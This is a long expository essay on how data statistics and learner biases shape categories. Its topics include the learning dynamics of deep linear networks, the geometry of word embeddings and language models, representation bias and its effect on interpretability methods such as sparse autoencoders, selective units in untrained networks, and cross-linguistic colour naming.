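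The network also learns broad distinctions before narrow ones in data sets with more than four items. Saxe and colleagues generated larger data sets by letting each property pass down a family tree with a small chance of changing at every branch. They proved that broader branches of the tree have larger singular values in these data sets, so the network always learns them earlier. An earlier simulation by Rogers and McClelland showed the same order in a nonlinear network, which separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species.

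Weak correlations may produce no category at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of m items and n properties hidden in a data set of M items and N properties. Each of the n properties occurs with probability p in the m items, and everything else occurs with a lower probability q. The network's success depends on a single number, the category's coherence:

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × mn/√(MN)

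If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first factor is 1. In a data set of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, so the network does not learn it, even though the correlations are in the data.

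### Which properties go into the table

The calculation starts from a list of properties that somebody has to compile, and the choice of properties can change which categories the network learns first. Suppose the two animals share two properties and the two plants share two, while canary and oak share one other property and so do salmon and rose. The squared singular value is 5 for the split that separates animals from plants and 3 for the split that separates canary and oak from salmon and rose, so the network learns the animal-plant split first. If we add two more shared properties to each of these last two pairs, the value for their split rises to 7 and the network learns it first, even though the four organisms are the same.

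Watanabe's theorem is the extreme case. If the table lists all 16 predicates possible for four objects, each object has 8 of them and shares 4 with every other object. Every contrast between objects then has the same squared singular value, 8 − 4 = 4, so nothing in the table makes the network learn one before another. People's senses and existing interests largely select and weight the properties they use, while in a simulation the experimenter does this.

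The theory also has some trouble with the basic level, the middle level of a hierarchy, at which people name things. It predicts that broad distinctions come first, but Rosch and colleagues found that young children also name things at the middle level. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming starts late, and that studies of infants who cannot yet speak suggest an order from broad to narrow. This seems right but limited. They also reply that the middle level can have the largest singular values if categories at that level are very unlike each other. In a symmetric hierarchy, however, this requires a bird and a fish to have less in common than an animal and a plant, which is hard to believe of any ordinary list of properties. Other statistics may do better. Corter and Gluck (1992) derived a measure of how useful a category is to the people who use it, which correctly predicted the basic level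 in both natural and artificial hierarchies.

### What depth changes

The learner still matters in this theory, and Saxe and colleagues isolated part of its influence by removing the hidden layer. The resulting shallow network has a single table of weights from items to properties. As *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains, extra layers do not increase what a linear network can represent, but they greatly change how it learns, and they bias it towards solutions with few modes. In the shallow network, the strength b of a mode follows

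τ db/dt = s − b

The factor a has gone, because the mode passes through only one layer. Starting from zero, b = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so every mode has completed the same fraction of its growth at any given time. For the four items, this is how much of each mode the two networks have learned at time 3.5τ:

| Mode | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 100% | 97% |
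| Animal against plant | 91% | 97% |
| Canary against salmon | 10% | 97% |

At this point the deep network treats the canary and the salmon as almost the same, and it makes mistakes that the data don't directly support. One is its prediction that a salmon flies. The first mode contributes ¼ once the network has learned it, because one of the four items flies. The second adds another ¼, because half of the animals fly. The prediction falls to the correct value of 0 only once the network has learned the third mode, which subtracts ½. At 3.5τ the deep network predicts 0.43 for the salmon and 0.53 for the canary. The shallow network predicts 0 for the salmon throughout, because its modes grow in step and cancel. Saxe and colleagues compare the deep network's error with that of children who believe that worms have bones.

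With enough training, both networks make the same predictions, and depth affects only the order in which the distinctions appear. If training stops early, depth also affects which distinctions the network has learned. The number of hidden units can have a permanent effect. A deep network with only two hidden units can represent at most two modes, and it does best by keeping the two strongest. However long it trains, it will separate animals from plants but not the canary from the salmon.

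Which items a network represents as similar also depends on its starting weights. When networks start from small random weights, their hidden representations end up the same except for a rotation, so two networks can have the same pattern of similarity between items without any matching units. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks starting from large random weights can learn identical predictions but differ in which items they represent as similar. A clustering algorithm run on their hidden layers might then find different categories, even though the networks have the same training data and behaviour.

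Changing the training objective can also remove the order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the analysis of Saxe and colleagues to a simplified model that learns to predict the next word. The model learns the strong modes of the text statistics first when trained with an ordinary squared-error objective, but learns all the modes at the same time with a suitably weighted version of that objective.

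### From word counts to the geometry of language models

We can count how often words occur near each other in a text, even though the text doesn't come with a table of items and properties. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn from these counts alone, and represent each word as a list of numbers, or a point in space. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) used such models to explain some shapes that researchers had found inside large language models, where the months lie on a circle and the years of history lie along a curve.

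Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur within the same short stretch of text. If the words were independent, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The theory uses the table

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ. For two words that occur together twice as often as chance would predict, M is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69. The main step of the derivation is a result that Karkada and other colleagues proved in 2025. A word2vec-like model with d dimensions learns the d strongest modes of M, each scaled by the square root of its strength. The limit on dimensions works like the limit on hidden units in the network of Saxe and colleagues.

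How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and hardly at all on which months they are. Four seasons are enough to show why this symmetry produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the weights (1, 0, −1, 0) form a mode with a strength of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and so do the weights (0, 1, 0, −1). With these two modes as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table contains only rates of co-occurrence.

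One of the two remaining modes is the same for every season, so it drops out when we compare them. The other has weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and strength 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3. It moves the seasons alternately up and down, which gives the circle a slight ripple. With more words there are more such waves. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as Karkada and colleagues found for both months and years, the faster waves are weaker, so the circle dominates. For years, which do not return to their starting point, the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples.

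Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of large language models, and found close agreement for months and years. They also worked out the pattern for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The states are unevenly spaced, so the exact formulas do not apply, and the agreement with the models is only qualitative.

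Karkada and colleagues then took the table M for the 25,000 words of their Wikipedia vocabulary, deleted all the entries that link one month to another, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. That order could come from the remaining data rather than the learner, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. When the researchers kept only the months and a handful of strongly seasonal words, they could still recover the order of the months, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers from "one" to "seventeen".

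The deletion affects 144 of 625 million entries, and the seasonal modes get their strength from the whole vocabulary, so they barely change. The learner also contributes. An embedding with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce every entry of the table, including the gaps left by the deletion, but one with 1,000 dimensions has to leave out the weaker modes, and the gaps largely disappear with them.

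The evidence is less direct for large language models, because the proofs and the deletion experiment cover only word embeddings. A language model whose representations of the months lie on the predicted circle may have learned the circle from pairwise counts or from richer statistics with the same symmetry. We would have to train models on altered text to find out which. Language models also use context, which the theory leaves out. Karkada and colleagues give the example of "May", which can be a month or a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it is the month, the circle becomes more regular from one layer to the next.

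The theory covers attributes that vary continuously, such as time and place. Related work by Korchinski and colleagues derives the geometry of word analogies from attributes with two values. Karkada and colleagues do not explain hierarchies, such as animal, bird and canary, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry of hierarchies to co-occurrence too. In the work on months and states, the researchers chose the words in advance and examined how the model arranged them. Co-occurrence explains that arrangement well, but whether an unsupervised method would pick out the months as a group from among 25,000 words also depends on the method.

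## How a learner's own biases shape its features

Rosch and colleagues argued that everyday categories follow clusters of correlated attributes. If so, people who sort unfamiliar objects without instruction should find such clusters when the objects contain them. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson expected to confirm this in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (1987), but found that people did not sort this way.

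### How people sort unfamiliar objects

The first experiment used ten drawings of cartoon animals, which varied in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Each property had two possible values, which we can write as 1 and 0. Medin and colleagues started from two opposite animals, 1111 and 0000, and made four variants of each by changing one property at a time. The animals therefore form two groups of five:

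| Around 1111 | Around 0000 |
|---|---|
| 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 |

Psychologists call this structure a family resemblance. The members of a group share most of their properties, but no single property belongs to all of them and to nothing outside the group. Students had to divide the drawings into two groups of five in a way that seemed natural or sensible. None produced the groups in the table, because every student sorted by a single property, for example by putting all the four-legged animals together.

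If we treat the ones and zeros as coordinates, the family-resemblance groups score better under k-means than the students' groups, with a lower within-cluster sum of squares (6.4 against 7.2). But if we stretch the coordinate for the property used in the one-property sort by a factor s, the first figure becomes 4.8 + 1.6s² and the second stays at 7.2. The one-property sort therefore scores better once s exceeds about 1.22. Perhaps the students sorted by one property because it stood out a little more than the others.

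Medin and colleagues concede that they did not make the properties equally noticeable. But in a version with six properties, the 19 of 20 students who sorted by a single property chose five different ones between them, most often head shape. Earlier experiments by Imai and Garner did control for how noticeable each property was, and overall similarity still did not determine how people grouped the objects, though those objects had fewer properties.

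The preference for sorting by a single property was also hard to change. When the experimenters asked students to use all the properties, all 32 recorded sorts still used only one. In another experiment, students heard that the animals belonged to two genetically related groups, and some of them also saw the best example of each group labelled as such. Of these 50 students, 49 sorted by a single property. Medin and colleagues then gave each property three values, so that no property would divide the animals evenly in two. Of 41 students, 14 still found a way to use a single property, for instance by looking for tiny differences among the medium-length tails.

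The result did change when there was a reason for the properties to go together. In one experiment, 38 students sorted descriptions of eight diseases that contained two perfect correlations between symptoms. One linked symptoms with an obvious connection, such as dizziness and earache, and the other linked symptoms without one, such as a sore throat and a skin rash. Twenty-one students sorted by the connected pair, 7 by the unconnected pair and 4 by a separate single symptom. The two correlations were equally strong, and each symptom belonged to a connected pair for half of the students, so the difference between 21 and 7 must come from what the students already knew about illness.

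Knowledge could also lead students to sort by family resemblance. Some students sorted descriptions of women whose traits suggested extroversion or introversion. When each description used different words for similar traits, 10 of 14 sorted by family resemblance. When the same few words recurred, only 3 of 12 did, but 8 of 13 did after a hint that half of the women were extroverts. In a final experiment with animal drawings, 9 of 24 students sorted by family resemblance after hearing that half of the animals could fly.

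Ahn and Medin (1989), in *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, later proposed that people begin by looking for a defining feature and build their initial categories from it. This fits the sorting experiments well, but people may not learn all their categories this way. Medin and colleagues cite work by Kemler-Nelson in which five-year-olds found categories defined by one feature harder than those based on overall similarity. Adults also preferred overall similarity when the task encouraged them to be less analytical. The bias towards a single property may therefore apply more to deliberate sorting, with all the items laid out at once, than to human learning in general.

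### Features that a network learns equally well

Neural networks also favour some of the properties available to them over others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one data set, either colour or shape alone was enough to predict the correct label perfectly. After training, a linear classifier could identify colour from the network's activations almost perfectly, but it identified shape much less accurately. In some layers, it identified shape even less accurately than it had before training.

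When shape and texture both predicted the label, the classifier decoded shape more accurately than texture. In each pair of properties, the network favoured the one that was easier to decode from an untrained network. In the elephant example, by contrast, image models relied more on the texture of the hide than on the animal's shape. Networks therefore do not always favour the same one, and which is easier to decode depends partly on the pictures.

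A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of 32 ones and zeros that contained an easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and a hard feature, which requires several. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, yet the network relied more on the easy feature even when that matched only 80% of the time. The training set had only 256 examples, and hard features take more data to learn, so a larger set might have changed the result.

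In these experiments, two features competed to predict the same label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network learned to compute both perfectly, including on examples it had not seen in training.

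They then asked how much of the variation in the network's activations each feature accounts for. To measure this, they predicted the activations from the value of the feature alone and calculated

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the activations)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of this kind in which the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature for around 5%. Such a difference between features that the network uses equally well is a representation bias.

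Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features sooner, so the 2024 experiments reversed the order by training the network on the hard feature first and adding the easy one only after the hard one was learnt. This narrowed the gap in variance between the two features, but the easy one still accounted for more.

Another part of the gap between easy and hard features comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is 1, a network can compute "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate signals, and a network can spread its activity over several of them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance all possible patterns of the four relevant inputs account for together. A gap remained when the network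 learned both features at once, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first. In some of these cases, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

The researchers also trained networks on features present in 50% or 10% of the examples, and the rarer features accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. They suggest that common features receive more updates and so develop earlier. But some of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature's presence moves the activations by a distance D, and the feature is present with probability p, it contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. That is 0.25D² for the common feature and 0.09D² for the rare one, which is 64% less even if the network represents both with the same D.

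These biases also appeared in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Features that came earlier in the required output tended to account for more variance. But the pattern had exceptions. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the common optimiser Adam, small networks were slightly biased towards the hard feature. Residual image networks, in which signals can skip layers, represented shape more strongly than colour although they learned colour first. The direction of the bias also changed when the researchers altered the task and added more objects to each picture.

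We therefore can't use a fixed formula to correct for the bias in an unfamiliar network. Most of these networks were also small and trained on artificial data, though Lampinen and colleagues cite compatible results by Fel and colleagues in larger networks trained on photographs.

### Why variance is a poor guide to computation

Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2025 that this matters for anyone who studies a system through its representations. Many standard analyses treat the variance of a signal as a measure of its importance. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions of greatest variance. In one of the 2024 networks, the top two components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but performance on the hard feature stayed at chance until the analysis kept at least four components. A researcher who plotted only the top two components would see two neat clusters and conclude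 that the network computes only one feature.

Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way, because networks with similar representations may compute different things. Representational similarity analysis measures whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, networks trained on the same hard features were sometimes less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

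Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case from cryptography. It lets a system calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the system can use information at every step that no simple method can read from its internal state. This proves that computation does not require readable representations. It isn't evidence that trained networks work this way, and Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses.

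Lampinen and colleagues argue that a researcher's conclusions are biased if the analysis draws attention to only some of the features that the network uses, even when it correctly reports a real difference between features. They have some sympathy with the objection that "bias" is the wrong word, since a feature with little variance really is different inside the network. In the 2024 experiments, a smaller push along the hard feature's direction was enough to reverse the network's answer about it.

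Changing the measure does not obviously help. Cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance, gave similar results. Ignoring variance altogether would give noise the same weight as real signals, and there is a lot of noise. For example, in the network with two outputs, all but two of the last layer's dimensions must be irrelevant to its behaviour.

Experiments that change the activations and observe the output provide stronger evidence, and they confirmed that both features in the small network affected its output. But researchers usually choose what to change by first looking for strong signals, so an intervention can confirm that a candidate feature matters without revealing features that nobody considered. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm another's contribution, making the first appear to be the only cause.

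Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of a network's behaviour and then looking for what produces each part. This is practical for a network with two outputs but much harder for a language model. Their argument is strongest against claims that a set of features is complete. As they acknowledge, it is no reason to doubt that the features with high variance are real.

Later work has built the distinction between the presence of a feature and its strength into a formal model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) writes a network's activations for an object X as

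f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

where Z(X) records which attributes the object has, M(X) is the strength with which the network represents each of them, A contains their directions, and η is noise. The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of Z is multiplied by the matching entry of M. The model treats M as a bias that depends on the data, the training objective and the architecture. Two networks can therefore agree on which attributes an object has and still differ in how strongly they represent them.

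### How reconstruction inherits the bias

Any method that minimises squared error when reconstructing activations will favour strong features. Suppose two features are active equally often and have perpendicular directions of length 1. When active, one has a strength of 3.16 and the other has a strength of 1, so their variances are in a ratio of about 10 to 1, like those of the easy and hard features. Leaving out the strong feature adds 3.16², or about 10, to the squared error each time it is active, while leaving out the weak one adds only 1. A method that can keep only one direction will therefore keep the strong feature.

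The sparsity penalty in an SAE widens the gap. Ignoring the learned offsets, a latent that represents a feature of strength a with a coefficient z contributes

(a − z)² + λz

to the loss. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a is less than λ/2. Without the latent, the loss would be a². For features above the threshold, the latent therefore saves (a − λ/2)² each time the feature is active. With λ = 1, that is 7.1 for the strong feature and 0.25 for the weak one, so a ratio of 10 to 1 has become 28 to 1. With λ = 2, a latent for the weak feature saves nothing, and training has no reason to keep one.

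Neither term of the loss depends on how the network uses the activations, so the weak feature could determine half of the network's outputs and still get no latent. To compare features that differ in frequency, we multiply each feature's reduction in loss by how often the feature is active. This fits the observation by Templeton and colleagues that rarer concepts require larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary or a smaller λ can recover weak features, but a small λ also reduces the penalty for representing noise.

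Lampinen and colleagues inferred this concern about SAEs from the loss but didn't test it. In some language models, variance is far more concentrated than in the small networks they studied. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined ten models, and in seven of them a single direction held at least 93% of the variance in the activations. In those seven, the 50 latents whose removal had the largest effect were less likely than the average latent to reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. This suggests that extreme concentration of variance makes the latents that seem most important less dependable, though it doesn't show that the SAEs missed weak features.

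### Selective units in networks without training

Some of a network's biases are present before training. Hermann and Lampinen gave an untrained image network pictures of large letters made up of copies of a smaller letter. A linear classifier trained on the activations of the network's last convolutional layer could identify either letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Other researchers have found, without using a classifier, single units in untrained networks that look specialised.

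Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network. When they showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots, they found units that responded selectively to particular numbers. Neurons in monkeys with no number training do this too, and the group proposed that such units could be the basis of an innate sense of number. Kim and colleagues published a fuller study in 2021. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek and colleagues, 2021) reported units that respond more to faces than to other images. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer were face-selective.

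No photograph of a face had shaped these weights, so the explanation has to lie in the architecture, the random weights, the test pictures or the rule for selecting units. (The shuffled AlexNet is a partial exception, because shuffling destroys the arrangement of the trained weights but keeps their values.)

A convolutional network's architecture contributes by combining signals. Each unit receives input from a small region of the layer below, so units in later layers respond to larger and more complicated parts of the picture. The share of face-selective units rose from 0.008% in the first convolutional layer to 0.491% in the third and 0.579% in the fifth.

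Combining responses with random weights can also produce a unit that prefers a particular number of dots. Suppose one unit's response grows steadily with the number of dots and another's starts to grow only above 8. A later unit that adds the first response and subtracts twice the second will respond most strongly to 8 dots. Among thousands of units with random positive and negative weights, some will have roughly these weights by chance.

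The test pictures matter because number is hard to separate from other quantities. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, note that density and area usually vary with number, and that some researchers think people estimate number from such quantities. If all dots are the same size, 16 dots cover 16 times the area of one. Giving each of the 16 dots a quarter of the diameter keeps the total area the same as for one dot, but makes the combined outline four times as long, so a unit that responds only to edges would still respond more to larger numbers.

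Jang and colleagues used three sets of dot pictures to guard against this problem. If a unit has the same preference in all three, that preference is harder to explain by any one of these quantities, though a combination of them could still explain it. Tests with faces have a similar problem. Faces may differ from the comparison images in roundness, contrast or the position of dark patches, and a unit can respond to one of these differences without detecting faces.

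The selection rule determines how many units count as specialised. Baek and colleagues required a difference, in either direction, between a unit's responses to faces and to other images, with a probability below 0.001 of arising by chance. If no unit distinguished faces from other images, about 22 of the 43,264 units would still pass by responding more strongly to faces. The actual average is 250, more than ten times as many, so chance variation in the responses does not explain it. But in the first two layers, the share of units that pass this way does not exceed the 0.05% expected by chance.

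A low probability rules out chance, but the units may still be responding to roundness or contrast rather than to faces. With so many random units, some will respond to almost any consistent difference between two sets of pictures. The count of 250 also treats the same filter at different positions in the picture as different units. The fifth layer has 256 filters, each applied at 169 positions, so a few filters could in principle supply all the face-selective units. This is unlikely, because Baek and colleagues found no significant difference between filters in the number of face-selective units.

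Counting the units selective for chairs, or for an arbitrary collection of photographs, would show whether the architecture produces more units selective for faces than for other images. If the numbers were similar, the face-selective units would be examples of how random networks generally respond differently to different kinds of picture. Researchers have since made a related comparison for language models by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on transformers with random weights.

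## Colour naming across languages and its competing explanations

The wavelength of light varies continuously, with no physical boundary between green and blue. English has a word for each, while many languages have one word for both. Even so, unrelated languages divide colours more similarly than they would by chance. Researchers have attributed this similarity to the colours around us, human vision, the demands of communication, and the biases of language learners. They can compare these explanations unusually well because speakers of more than a hundred languages have named the same set of colour samples.

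### What recurs and what varies

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages. They asked speakers to pick the best example of each basic colour word from an array of Munsell chips, which are standard samples ordered by hue, lightness and saturation. Speakers of a language agreed more on the best example of a word than on its boundaries, and the best examples from different languages fell close together. Berlin and Kay concluded that languages draw on a common stock of eleven categories and acquire words for them in a roughly fixed order, starting with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, and then the rest, such as brown and pink.

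Many of these speakers lived in California and also knew English, which may have made their answers more alike. The World Color Survey (1976–1980) therefore studied 110 unwritten languages spoken in small, non-industrial societies. According to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, the survey interviewed an average of 24 speakers of each language. Each speaker named 330 colour chips one at a time, in a fixed random order. Ten of the chips were black, white or grey, and the other 320 combined 40 hues with eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available.

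The survey used few dull or pale chips, so we know little about how people categorise those colours, as Jraissati and Douven (2018) point out in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space*. The instructions were also complicated, and field workers may have applied them differently. In *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) tested whether this matters by running two extreme versions of the task, one with free choice of words and one with a fixed list. Their participants were English speakers, Bolivian Spanish speakers and the Tsimane', who farm, hunt and forage in lowland Bolivia. In each group, ranking the chips by how precisely people's words identified them gave similar results in both versions, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.92.

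In 2003 Kay and Terry Regier analysed the survey statistically and found that colour categories cluster around certain points, which tend to have simple names in English. This tendency across many languages does not imply that every language has the same categories, and the best-known evidence against that stronger claim comes from the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea. Steels and Belpaeme report that Davidoff, Roberson and their colleagues found that the best examples of Berinmo colour words differ substantially from those of English ones. Berinmo has a single word, *nol*, for most greens and blues, and its boundary with *wor*, which includes yellow, runs through what English speakers call green. Berinmo speakers were better at telling colours apart when the colours fell on opposite sides of this boundary, but not when they fell on opposite sides of the English boundary between green and blue.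 English speakers showed the reverse. Davidoff, Roberson and their colleagues also argued that Eleanor Rosch had misinterpreted her earlier memory experiments, which seemed to show that people everywhere remember the same focal colours best.

People who speak the same language can also differ a lot in how they name colours. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* describes how Hadza speakers in Tanzania named 23 coloured tiles. Speakers named only 11.7 of the tiles on average, and "don't know" was the most common answer. Each tile still received about eight different names across the sample. When the tiles were grouped by the name each speaker gave them, 74% of the groups fell entirely within one of the supposedly universal categories found in other languages. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because small groups often fall within a single category by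 chance, and a group of one tile always does.

An explanation therefore has to account for both the clustering in the survey data and exceptions such as the Berinmo results. The exceptions would be hard to explain if colour categories were fixed at birth, and purely conventional categories should not cluster.

### Clustering the colours of photographs

Colour categories may reflect clusters already present in the environment. *Computing color categories* (Yendrikhovskij, 2000) tested this by running k-means on the colours of 630 natural images. It used the cluster centres to predict where colour categories should lie, and the order in which new clusters appeared as k increased to predict the order in which languages acquire them. Yendrikhovskij reports that the predictions were "in general" consistent with Berlin and Kay's findings and with a later study of colour naming by Boynton and Olson.

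A general consistency does not show how close the match is or what produces it. Yendrikhovskij measured the distances between colours in CIELUV, a colour space based on measurements of how human observers match colours. CIELUV stretches the coordinates so that equal distances look about equally different. As with the stretched rectangle, a different stretch can produce different clusters from the same points. The clusters therefore depend on human vision as well as on the photographs, and their resemblance to human categories does not show how much the data contributed.

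We can separate the two by keeping the colour space fixed and changing the data, which is what Steels and Belpaeme did when they repeated the analysis. They drew 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and another 25,000 from photographs of streets, shops and other urban scenes. A third set contained 25,000 random draws from the Munsell chips, with every chip equally likely, so it had no information about how common each colour is. They extracted 11 clusters from each set and compared them with the basic colour categories of English speakers:

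| Source of the clusters | Correlation with human categories |
|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 0.615 |
| Urban scenes | 0.580 |
| Random chips | 0.562 |

Most of the match remains when the colour frequencies are uninformative. The natural clusters also correlated slightly better with the random ones (0.622) than with the urban ones (0.593). The advantage of natural scenes over random chips is only about 0.05, too small to be strong evidence in a comparison of three sets of clusters.

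Steels and Belpaeme also clustered colours from the same photographs in two standard colour spaces, CIELUV and CIELAB, and the resulting clusters differed considerably. Both spaces approximate human vision, so even a modest change in how a learner perceives colour can shift the categories it forms.

When simulated learners each clustered their own sample of colours, however, their categories varied about half as much between learners if the samples came from photographs rather than random chips. A shared environment therefore makes learners' categories more alike, but not necessarily closer to human ones.

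Steels and Belpaeme note that people who speak the same language have the same colour categories even when they grow up in different surroundings, while neighbouring peoples who speak different languages, as in Papua New Guinea, often have different ones. This counts against the idea that the environment explains why colour categories differ between languages. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the environment explains what languages have in common, because nearly everyone sees blood, leaves and the sky.

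Counting pixels may be the wrong way to describe an environment, because half of a landscape photograph can be sky, which people may rarely need to talk about. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* instead takes the average colours of objects in photographs, such as apples and bananas, and groups them by how well the groups help to identify the objects. It reports some success in finding distinct colour classes. This changes the claim, because the categories now depend on what somebody wants to do with the colours.

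### The shape of perceptual colour space

If random chips give almost as good a match as photographs, much of the structure may come from perceptual colour space itself. *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (Regier, Kay and Khetarpal, 2007) develops this possibility from a proposal by Jameson and D'Andrade. On this account, perceptual colour space has an irregular shape, and languages tend to divide it in ways that group similar colours and separate dissimilar ones. The paper offers this as an alternative to two older views: that categories form around universal focal colours, and that linguistic convention fixes their boundaries.

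Their measure of a good division compares every pair of chips. Let s(x, y) be the similarity of two chips, which is 1 if they look the same and falls towards 0 as their distance in CIELAB grows. A division scores

W = Σ s(x, y) + Σ (1 − s(x, y))

where the first sum is over pairs in the same category and the second is over pairs in different categories. Suppose there are three colours, with a similarity of 0.8 between a and b, 0.6 between b and c, and 0.3 between a and c. Putting a with b and leaving c on its own scores 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.9. Putting all three together scores 1.7, and putting b with c scores 1.5. The measure contains no information about how often anyone sees or mentions a colour.

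Regier and colleagues then tested whether real languages score well because of where their boundaries are, or whether any compact set of categories would score as well. They rotated each language's map of the chips around the hue circle, moving every boundary by the same number of columns. This preserved the number of categories and their outlines on the chart. If every step in hue were equally large and the space were otherwise regular, every rotation would have the same score. Real systems tended to score higher than their rotated versions, so their boundaries seem to follow irregularities in the space.

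This control is stronger than a comparison with random divisions, most of which would scatter each category across the chart and score badly for that reason alone. But some of the irregularity comes from the chips. The highest available saturation differs between hues, so the survey chips form a lopsided surface in CIELAB that bulges at yellow. Chips of equal saturation might therefore give different best divisions, even with the same human observers.

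The measure also works less well for languages with many colour words. Regier and colleagues considered at most six categories. In *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Jraissati and Douven (2017) found its results unsatisfactory for eleven categories, the number common in industrialised societies, and mixed for seven to ten. They suggest that other criteria become important as colour vocabularies grow. This is plausible, because the first few divisions can follow the largest irregularities in the space, leaving smaller ones for later divisions.

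### Agents that have to agree

Speakers of the same language have much more similar colour categories than speakers of different languages do, and a theory of human vision alone does not explain this. Steels and Belpaeme looked for an explanation by building artificial agents that all had the same simulated colour vision, based on CIELAB, and the same kind of neural network for representing categories.

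In the basic task, an agent saw four of 1,269 Munsell chips and had to find a category that fitted only one of them. Empiricist agents learned categories individually from this task. Nativist agents inherited fixed categories, and the more successful half of each generation survived and produced slightly mutated copies. Culturalist agents learned categories while playing a guessing game. A speaker named the category of one chip, the hearer pointed to the chip it took the word to mean, and the speaker then revealed the right one. Language could affect the categories because success strengthened both the link between word and category and the category itself.

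All three kinds of agent learned to tell the chips apart. To see whether they did so with the same categories, Steels and Belpaeme ran five populations of each kind, which differed only in their random starting points. They measured the average distance between two agents' sets of categories, with 0 for identical sets:

| Source of categories | Within a population | Between populations |
|---|---|---|
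| Individual learning | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Genetic evolution | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |
| Learning with language | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |

Individual learners developed colour categories that differed almost as much within a population as between populations. Genetic evolution and language both produced agreement within a population, and the agents with language communicated successfully in about 90% of games. But no mechanism produced agreement between populations, although they all had the same vision, colour chips and task. Those constraints allow many adequate solutions, and each population settled on one.

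Genetic evolution adapted much more slowly than individual learning. When the researchers added new colours to a simple environment, individual learners needed a couple of dozen more games to adjust, while genetic evolution needed about 20 generations. The simulation can't show whether human colour categories are innate, but if they were, it would be surprising for neighbouring peoples to differ in them as much as some do.

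The agents in the table saw chips that did not reflect how often each colour occurs in the world. In further experiments with colours from photographs, individual learners' categories were more alike but still differed noticeably. Steels and Belpaeme conclude that relying on clustering alone would be risky when building robots that need to communicate.

The average over many populations can have a pattern even when individual populations differ, so the divergence in these results does not rule out the survey's clusters. In *Explaining Universal Colour Categories through a Constrained Acquisition Process*, Bleys and Belpaeme (2005) pooled the categories of 105 simulated societies, following the statistical procedure of Kay and Regier. The pooled categories had peaks at certain colours, whereas purely arbitrary conventions would have given a flat distribution. Bleys and Belpaeme attribute the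 peaks to slight biases that all the agents shared and that cultural learning made visible.

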